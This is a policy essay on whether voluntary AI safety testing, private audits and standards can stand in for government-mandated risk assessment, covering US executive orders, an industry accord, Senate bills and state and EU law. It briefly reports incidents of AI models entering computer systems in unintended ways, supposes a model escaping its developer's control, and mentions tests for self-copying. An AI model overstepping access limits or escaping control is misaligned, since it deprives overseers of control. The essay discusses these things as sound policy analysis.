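# Voluntary AI Safety Testing and Standards Bodies as Substitutes for Mandatory Government Risk Assessment

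## What mandatory assessment, voluntary testing and standards are

AI safety testing means checking whether an AI system can cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this testing themselves. A government can require them to test, specify what the tests must cover and demand the results. It can also leave these decisions to the developers, the outside testers they choose to give access, and the bodies that write voluntary technical standards. People still disagree about whether voluntary testing and standards can replace a legal requirement, above all in the United States, which began requiring developers to report safety test results in January 2024 and stopped a year later.

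The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A rule written early may lock in a measure that does not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

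### One imagined release

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it in six weeks. Its staff start with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They might give laboratory-planning problems to two groups of people with no training in biology, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Another team looks for gaps in the model's safeguards by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. This work produces results, but nobody has yet vouched for the model. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) makes the same distinction for products in general. This primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency without regulatory powers, explains that a test supplies information about whether a product meets its requirements, and that stating that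 it does is a separate act.

A risk assessment uses test results to estimate how likely harm is and how severe it could be. Larch now has to consider who will get access to the model, which safeguards will prevent malicious customers from misusing it, and whether a thief could copy its weights (the numerical parameters that make it up). With strong safeguards, a model may pose little risk despite an alarming score in biology. A model may also pass every test and still be dangerous because the tests missed the ability that mattered. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations as one of five branches of risk assessment, alongside work on downstream impacts and on loss of control. A law that requires "testing" therefore requires much less than a law that requires a risk assessment.

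In its document, Larch claims that it ran the tests on the final version of the model, that it keeps the weights behind strict access controls, and that its board saw the results before setting the launch date. In an audit, people outside the team responsible check whether such claims are true and such controls work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Evaluation, which the paper defines more broadly than most testers would, measures or analyses the company's systems and the organisation around them. The paper calls for auditors to have access to non-public information for both, because what companies publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened a bad finding.

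The value of an audit depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. If Larch announces that it has passed an audit, it makes sense to ask what level of assurance the audit provided.

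The auditor also needs a standard to check against. A standard is an agreed written specification of a product, process or measurement, and it is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. Carnahan and Phelps explain the two main types with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test it. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel. For Larch, a performance standard might cap the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, while a design standard would prescribe a particular filter. Carnahan and Phelps favour performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention, but a performance standard is only as good as its test, and AI testing is young. A product can also meet a standard and still be unsafe in ways the standard does not cover. In their example, a safety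 standard for a coffee pot's cord does not cover the heating element. Similarly, Larch could meet every clause of an information-security standard and still sell a model that gives dangerous help with pathogens.

A supplier's declaration of conformity is Larch's own statement that it meets a standard, while a certification is such a statement made by an independent assessor. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration suitable where failing to meet the standard would do little damage, or where there are penalties or a way to take the product off the market. By that rule, it is poorly suited to the gravest AI risks unless someone imposes penalties, and a company that has published its model's weights for download cannot withdraw them.

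Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough to certify or audit. According to the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it conforms, and a buyer may test it too, but only a third party may certify or accredit.

### What a legal requirement adds

Nothing in Larch's six weeks has needed a government. Larch could do all of it by choice, or skip any part of it. A required assessment supplies five functions that a company would otherwise supply for itself or go without:

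- **Trigger:** a rule that decides which models or companies need an assessment, and when.
- **Content:** the dangers that the assessment must cover, and sometimes the method.
- **Independent check:** someone other than the developer confirms the work.
- **Disclosure:** the results go to a regulator, to the public, or to both.
- **Consequence:** something happens to a developer that skips the assessment or gets a bad result, such as a fine or a delayed release.

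Mandatory assessment does not require civil servants to run the tests. Carnahan and Phelps describe how US law requires children's products to be tested by an independent third party, which may be a private laboratory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission backs this requirement with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. The state decides who must test and the consequences of failure, while others run the tests. Whether testing is mandatory is therefore a separate question from whether a public or private body does it, although people often argue about the two together.

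The trigger for mandatory assessment is especially hard to set for AI because a model's danger comes from its capability, which nobody can measure until the model exists. A company can calculate the computing power for a training run before it begins, so regulators have tended to use that as a stand-in. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by capability, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, arguing that capability bears more directly on risk. Their definition is closer to what regulators care about but harder to apply in advance, because a developer cannot be certain before training whether its model will meet it.

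### What "voluntary" and "substitute" can mean

A scheme can be voluntary in the sense that a company is free to choose whether to join, which test to use, or whether to act on the result. A scheme may allow some of these freedoms and not others. No manufacturer has to join ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy-efficiency label, but one that does cannot simply certify its own products, because the programme relies on independent certification to protect the label. A frontier developer that writes its own safety framework, with no outside party to enforce it, keeps all three freedoms. The June 2026 executive order on government access to new models lets developers choose whether to join, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

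A legal requirement can also cover only part of the testing process. When the American reporting duty took effect in January 2024, companies had to give the government their safety test results but still largely chose their own tests. They had committed to a set of test categories, but Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that they did not yet have to meet a common standard for the tests.

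"Substitute" is similarly ambiguous. In the behavioural sense, voluntary practice may grow when a duty disappears, as firms, customers or insurers fill the gap. A researcher could check this by counting tests before and after a repeal. In the functional sense, voluntary practice substitutes for the duty if it achieves the same results, including covering developers who would rather not take part. In the legal sense, a law may accept a voluntary standard or a private certificate as proof of compliance, or it may create a safe harbour, which shields a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration does something similar for workplace equipment. It requires products to meet safety requirements, recognises private laboratories to assess them, and audits the laboratories against international standards and its own policies.

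Evidence for one sense of "substitute" proves little about another. Testing might grow rapidly after a legal duty to assess risk is repealed and still miss the one company or danger that the duty would have caught. A legislature might also accept a certificate that makes nobody safer. Even supporters of private scrutiny distinguish these senses. Brundage and colleagues, who want an industry of private AI auditors, argue that auditing complements regulation and companies' internal practices rather than replacing them, because auditors need meaningful standards and companies need strong incentives to comply.

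### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the reporting duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law for securing the nation's defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health.

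The order set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, to apply until the department defined its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days.

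Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model weights, and their red-team results. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had not tested its model for biological risks had no results to report on that subject.

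On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The department estimated that compliance would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It judged that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the reliance on computing thresholds.

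The Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters. This seems slightly at odds with its judgement, weeks earlier, that hardly any model in use was over the reporting threshold. Companies may have reported on models still in development, or on smaller ones, but the department did not explain this or describe what the tests had found. The Defense Production Act bars publication of such information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

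The duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the whole order. The order was one of 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which gives no reason specific to AI. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that Trump called the requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The Commerce rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

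The duty only partly supplied the five functions. It had a clear trigger and, in its four subjects, some content, but it provided for no outside check of the results and required disclosure only to the government. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", but neither the reporting section of the order nor the draft rule gave anyone the power to hold a release back. According to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report from January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did not say what action might follow from the information. The legal basis partly explains this, since the department was using a power to collect information about industry. The duty that the United States gave up in 2025 was only to report, which is well short of a required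 risk assessment, so a voluntary scheme that merely matches it has met a low standard. The voluntary arrangements of 2026, the June order and the Accord that six companies signed in September, have to be judged against a higher one, an assessment that supplies all five functions.

Some people would rely on voluntary testing, others would require assessment by law, and others would have the government license private assessors. They disagree about whether firms will test when no law makes them, whether firms will keep their promises once doing so becomes expensive or slow, and whether firms' tests find the dangers that matter. They also disagree about whether standards bodies and private assessors can provide a real check without state backing, and about who should have the power to stop a release if a test finds something alarming.

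## The case for relying on voluntary testing

The Trump administration is the most powerful defender of the view that AI developers should test their models without being legally required to. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). It acted on this preference in June with an executive order that invited developers to show the government new models before release, and in September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies pledged to control and audit themselves. Much of Trump's own political movement, however, favours regulating AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

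### The June 2026 order

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but postponed because he worried that such a policy could dull America's technological edge (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He said on 21 May that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI and crypto czar", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played a key role in lobbying him not to sign. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*).

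The order's tests concern hacking. The order gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and CISA, which protects civilian networks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and the Department of War. The director of NIST advises on the benchmarks.

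Secrecy has a practical advantage, since a developer cannot train its model to pass a test it has never seen. It also means that Larch, the imagined company with a model to release in six weeks, cannot work out whether its model is covered and has to ask the government. Under the voluntary framework that the order called for, a developer can find out from the government whether its model meets the definition, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners.

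Early access lasts at most thirty days and ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The aim, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, is partly to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". If a power company can use a new model to find security holes in its own systems before criminals have it, early access does some good even if nobody considers stopping the release. Larch could choose never to make contact, or it could hand over its model for ten days, learn that it is alarmingly good at breaking into networks, and still release it on schedule.

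The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before they can be sold, but Tech Policy Press found the same prohibition in both the May draft and the final text. The White House went further on social media and denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models at all, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's coercive measures are aimed at users, and direct the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who break into computers with AI, under existing criminal laws, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues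 (2026) explain.

Some lawyers doubt that the scheme will stay as optional as it looks. Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications", because it creates a review window and a testing process inside the government where neither existed. Developers that sell to federal agencies, or hope to, may find it hard to refuse to take part. That would improve coverage, but the scheme would then work because refusing had consequences, which is awkward for those who defend it as voluntary.

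Rubin and colleagues give 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the framework. The agencies finished it that month, but CBS News reported in September that the government had not published it. Officials and the developers who take part can still follow an unpublished framework, but nobody else can check what a developer has agreed to or what officials do when a model alarms them.

### The Accord

The Accord came together quickly. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceX in later White House statements) signed it on 29 September, the same day an AI bill stalled in the Senate. Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the pledge at a White House state dinner the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is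 for signatures.

Its substance is four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
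2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Large companies handle their accounts in a similar way, with a finance department, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. The structure is sensible, partly because a board committee that hears directly from the auditor makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result. But company law and securities regulators back financial audits, and nothing comparable backs the audits in the Accord. The Accord states that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" implement the four layers, but it sets no penalty for those that do not. An auditor's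 findings go to the board, and the Accord does not require the company to publish them or send them to the government.

It also gives little detail on who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from a stricter rule, but her question is fair. Other industries use accreditation to answer it. Without accreditation, a signatory could meet the third layer with a firm that has never tested a frontier model, or with one that takes most of what the company tells it on trust. Brundage and colleagues place audits that rely on trust in this way at the bottom of their scale of assurance.

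Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary objecting that AI cannot conceive of morality and that corporate boardrooms are not known for it. The objection about AI is misplaced because executives made the promise, but the one about boardrooms has more force, because the pledge depends on executives continuing to honour it when a competitor is about to release something better.

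The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, they accepted that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. A supporter can read this as a sensible sequence in which companies find out what works and legislators copy it later. But legislators can do that only if they see the results, which the Accord does not require anyone to share with them.

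The government has since added some follow-up. In early October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

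On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for the standards it is supposed to check, which the audited company will have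 written.

### Measured against the five functions

The table shows how far the two arrangements supply the five functions of a required assessment.

| Function | June 2026 order | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; the developer decides whether to take part | Applies to frontier models at the six companies that signed |
| Content | Advanced cyber capabilities, on classified benchmarks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended access to systems; each company writes its own minimum standards |
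| Independent check | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | An external auditor that the company chooses and hires |
| Disclosure | To the government, from developers that take part; framework unpublished as of September 2026 | To a committee of the company's board |
| Consequence | None for declining; no power to hold back a release | None in the text |

The order improves on the 2024 reporting duty by letting officials examine the model itself. Under that duty, companies sent the government the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run. But the order's coverage is narrower. The old duty applied to every company above the threshold and covered four subjects, including biological weapons. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a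 covered model.

The Accord covers biology, but in that area the company sets the standard and pays the auditor. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, Google, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre assess early versions of their models. This may fill part of the gap for those three companies.

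Neither arrangement includes a penalty for noncompliance. The FTC chairman's role in the task force suggests a possible one, since the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and might bring a case against a signatory that advertised an audit it never had. But that case would depend on the false statement, so the FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that dismissed its auditor and said nothing about it.

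The voluntary arrangements fall well short of replicating a required assessment, but their defenders mostly argue that replicating one would be a mistake. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks and two other White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, have pushed for rapid deployment with minimal regulation, and the wider "accelerationist" camp believes that regulation causes more harm than good. The defenders' case has five premises, some stronger than others.

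### Rules go stale

AI changes faster than governments write rules. The reporting duty that President Biden created lasted almost fifteen months, and the Commerce Department's permanent version was still a proposal when it ended. The industry trained several generations of models in that time. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. Its clause on models that enter computer systems in unintended ways followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and two of the three reports dated from that August and September, too recently for any agency to have issued a regulation in response.

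Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has drawn a similar lesson from the growth of the internet in the 1990s, when the United States deliberately kept regulation light. The SANDBOX Act, a bill he introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hinder a new product.

The weakness of this premise is that some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. A statute that names a particular biology test will be outdated within a year or two, but a requirement to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon will stay current if somebody can update the method. The June order works this way, directing officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmarks and letting them set the threshold, so the tests can change without a new order. If the NSA can keep a test current for developers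 who volunteer, it could presumably do the same if testing were mandatory.

Defenders can answer that flexible powers bring their own delays. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so a regulator with a broad mandate to keep AI tests up to date might spend years in court over what the mandate allows. That is a real drawback and a good argument for careful drafting, but it does not show that a duty to assess would itself become outdated. The premise works best against laws that prescribe a technical method or, like the old reporting duty, set a fixed threshold for computing power that may not stay meaningful.

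### The expertise sits in the firms

The people who trained a model know the most about it. They have the weights, the training records, the computing power to run large tests, and staff whom a government would struggle to hire. The White House (2026) accordingly recommends, in its proposed national framework for AI, that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards and create no new federal body to make AI rules.

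However, a developer that knows how to find a danger may not want to report it. Its biologists may be the best in the world at spotting a dangerous answer, but they may also face pressure to stay quiet if the company has announced a launch date. A law mandating assessment could still use their knowledge by leaving the testing to developers' own staff and having someone else check the work.

The premise that only the companies have the relevant expertise is also just partly true. On some of the gravest subjects, the government knows more than they do. Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon can depend on classified information that a developer may not have. The June order put the NSA in charge of the benchmarks for something like this reason, so it is evidence against the premise, even though the people who wrote it favour voluntary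 testing.

What remains is an argument about candour, and I think it is the better part of the premise. — 

A company that cooperates by choice may show officials unfinished results, raise concerns that a standard form wouldn't cover, and have its engineers explain both, whereas a company under legal compulsion tends to send what its lawyers approve. The reporting duty also gave developers a mild reason to test less, because they had nothing to report from a test they never ran. A law that required the tests as well would remove that incentive, but it could not compel frankness. Voluntary schemes may also get less frankness when the news is bad, because a developer with something to hide can stay away.

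### Customers and courts already punish failure

The case for relying on voluntary testing is that developers already have good reasons to test their models, and a legal duty mostly adds paperwork. A bank that buys access to a model does not want it to leak account details, and can switch to another developer. Insurers can refuse cover, injured people can sue, and a company whose model causes a scandal loses customers and staff. At the signing of the Accord, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

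These pressures work well for harms that fall on the customer but badly for very large harms that fall on strangers. Suppose Larch is worth $20 billion and its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would gain if Larch spent up to that much to remove the risk. But Larch cannot pay out more than it has, so its own expected loss is one thousandth of $20 billion, or $20 million, and an owner who cared only about money would spend no more than that on prevention. The real incentive might be smaller still, since the victims would have to prove in court that the disaster would not have happened without the model.

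Defenders reply that the gap narrows as a company's assets grow, and that Google and Meta are worth far more than Larch. They add that executives care about more than money, and that legislators could make developers carry more insurance, or make it easier to sue them, without requiring any assessment. Small failures, which are much more common than disasters, may also teach companies habits that prevent large ones.

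But customers, insurers and courts all need information, and the 2026 arrangements supply very little of it. The government's benchmarks are classified, and the Accord's auditors report to the board. An insurer that wanted to charge a careless developer more would have to negotiate for evidence that neither scheme requires anyone to release. Anyone who expects the market to discipline AI companies should want the audit results published, which a legal requirement could secure.

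### Licensing favours incumbents

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million assessment would take a quarter of the yearly revenue of a developer that brings in $20 million, while a developer that brings in $20 billion would hardly notice it. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep smaller ones out. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested asking whether safety regulations that a big incumbent requests are for the public's benefit or the incumbent's. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation for its own advantage. The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* applies the argument to state laws, saying that fifty different sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups.

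The argument is much stronger against licences than against assessments, and it depends on where the threshold is set. A licensing office can delay a newcomer for months, but the reporting duty would have taken about two and a half full-time jobs across the whole industry, based on the Commerce Department's estimate of the hours. A company could afford its share of that work if it had the money for a training run of 10^26 operations. A full risk assessment with an outside audit would cost a good deal more, but still little compared with training such a model.

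Defenders of voluntary testing are right to worry, though, that a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies every year as computing power gets cheaper. Someone would have to raise it to prevent this, and agencies seldom ask for a narrower remit.

They should worry about the Accord for the same reasons. Six very large companies signed it, the chief executive of one helped shape it, and the six will meet to work out standards and best practices. If big customers demand those standards, or if Congress writes them into law, a start-up will have to meet requirements that its largest competitors drafted. The start-up could at least object to a public rule during its comment period.

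### Delay helps rivals abroad

This premise seems to matter most to the administration. It was Trump's stated reason for calling off the May signing, and the next version of the order cut the review period by two thirds. *Winning the Race*, the US federal government's AI action plan of July 2025, treats AI as a contest for global dominance and red tape as an obstacle to winning it. The argument is that if an American developer has to wait three months for approval and a Chinese one does not, the most capable models will eventually come from a country where American safety rules have no force.

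An assessment delays a release only if it takes longer than the developer's own pre-launch work or has to wait until that work is finished. Larch plans six weeks between the end of training and its launch. A 30-day review fits within that period if it runs alongside the other work, but a 90-day review does not. The 2024 reporting duty delayed nothing because nobody had to wait for a response. Delay is therefore a good argument against long approval queues but a poor one against a duty to assess and report. People who oppose both often apply it equally to both.

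Defenders can reply that even a month's delay is too long when developers replace their best models every few months, and that deadlines tend to slip once an agency can block a release. They may well be right about the month. But a delay that hurts the country also hurts the company, which has rivals at home as well as in China. A developer whose own tests turn up something worrying will feel the same pressure to go ahead, and the order and the Accord leave the decision entirely to the developer. Putting more weight on the race therefore makes it harder to explain why a company would stop voluntarily.

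## The case for assessment required by law

By late 2026, some of the companies racing to develop frontier AI were asking for a law to slow them down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation to make risk assessment compulsory. OpenAI's leaders published a similar plea a few hours later. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, count Google DeepMind among the companies that asked for strict limits that day. Several senators had already proposed bills. All these proposals would have someone outside the company examine a frontier model with or without its developer's consent, but they differ on whether anyone could then stop the model.

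### What the proposals would require

In July 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put forward the Secure AI Act, which would make the voluntary access in the June order compulsory. A developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would test the model and send back guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a licence. A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is about 0.2% of daily revenue.

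The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The phrase about modification matters because a customer can sometimes retrain a model to recover abilities that its developer removed. The bill sets no computing threshold, and a new board based at NIST would write the tests used to decide which models qualify.

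Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if a threat was imminent. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so it is unclear how many senators supported it.

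Negotiators from both parties had meanwhile been working on a different text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

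The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is older and tougher. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Energy Department, whose laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced systems, and developers could not deploy such systems without taking part. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine at no less than $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. It lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, as the latest action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later.

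Dario Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a developer would have to assess risks each time it began work on a new model or tried to deploy one internally. An outside auditor, either a federal agency or a private body with a government licence, would check the work. The government could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) also describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one.

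The most important difference between this outline and the Senate bills is timing, because the bills set their deadlines by counting back from release. A developer can use a model in-house to write code and run experiments for months before selling it. The model could escape its developer's control, or a thief could copy its weights, before Warner's bills required anyone to examine it. Amodei's trigger would cover this period, but it would be harder to enforce because the start of a training run, unlike a product launch, is not public.

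Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, and their leaders want a bill. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may not welcome one.

### What binding law already requires

Frontier developers already have legal duties, mostly under California and European Union law. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. For models already on the European market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

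| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations in training; most duties need yearly revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Assessment | Developer follows the framework it wrote | Developer follows the framework it wrote | Required directly, with testing and risk reduction |
| Independent check | None required | None required | The Commission can test a model itself |
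| Disclosure | Framework and summaries to the public; incidents to the state | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | Mainly to the Commission |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |

The American laws mainly require publication. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The statute defines the catastrophes the framework must address, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but lets the developer choose the tests and decide what counts as a bad result. If Larch, the imagined company, wrote a framework with weak tests, followed it fully and described it truthfully, California would have few grounds to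 penalize it.

Earlier drafts show that this was deliberate. One draft required developers to tell the public whether they could shut down their own models in an emergency, but did not require them to be able to. An analysis for the California Assembly describes that clause as "a disclosure requirement only." The same draft required yearly outside audits, delayed to give an auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, but kept a duty to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

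A law of this kind can still have some force, because a developer that breaks its published framework breaks the law, which is not true of breaking the Accord. How much force it has depends on the officials who enforce it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The approach is also spreading. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, closely tracks the state laws on frameworks and transparency reports.

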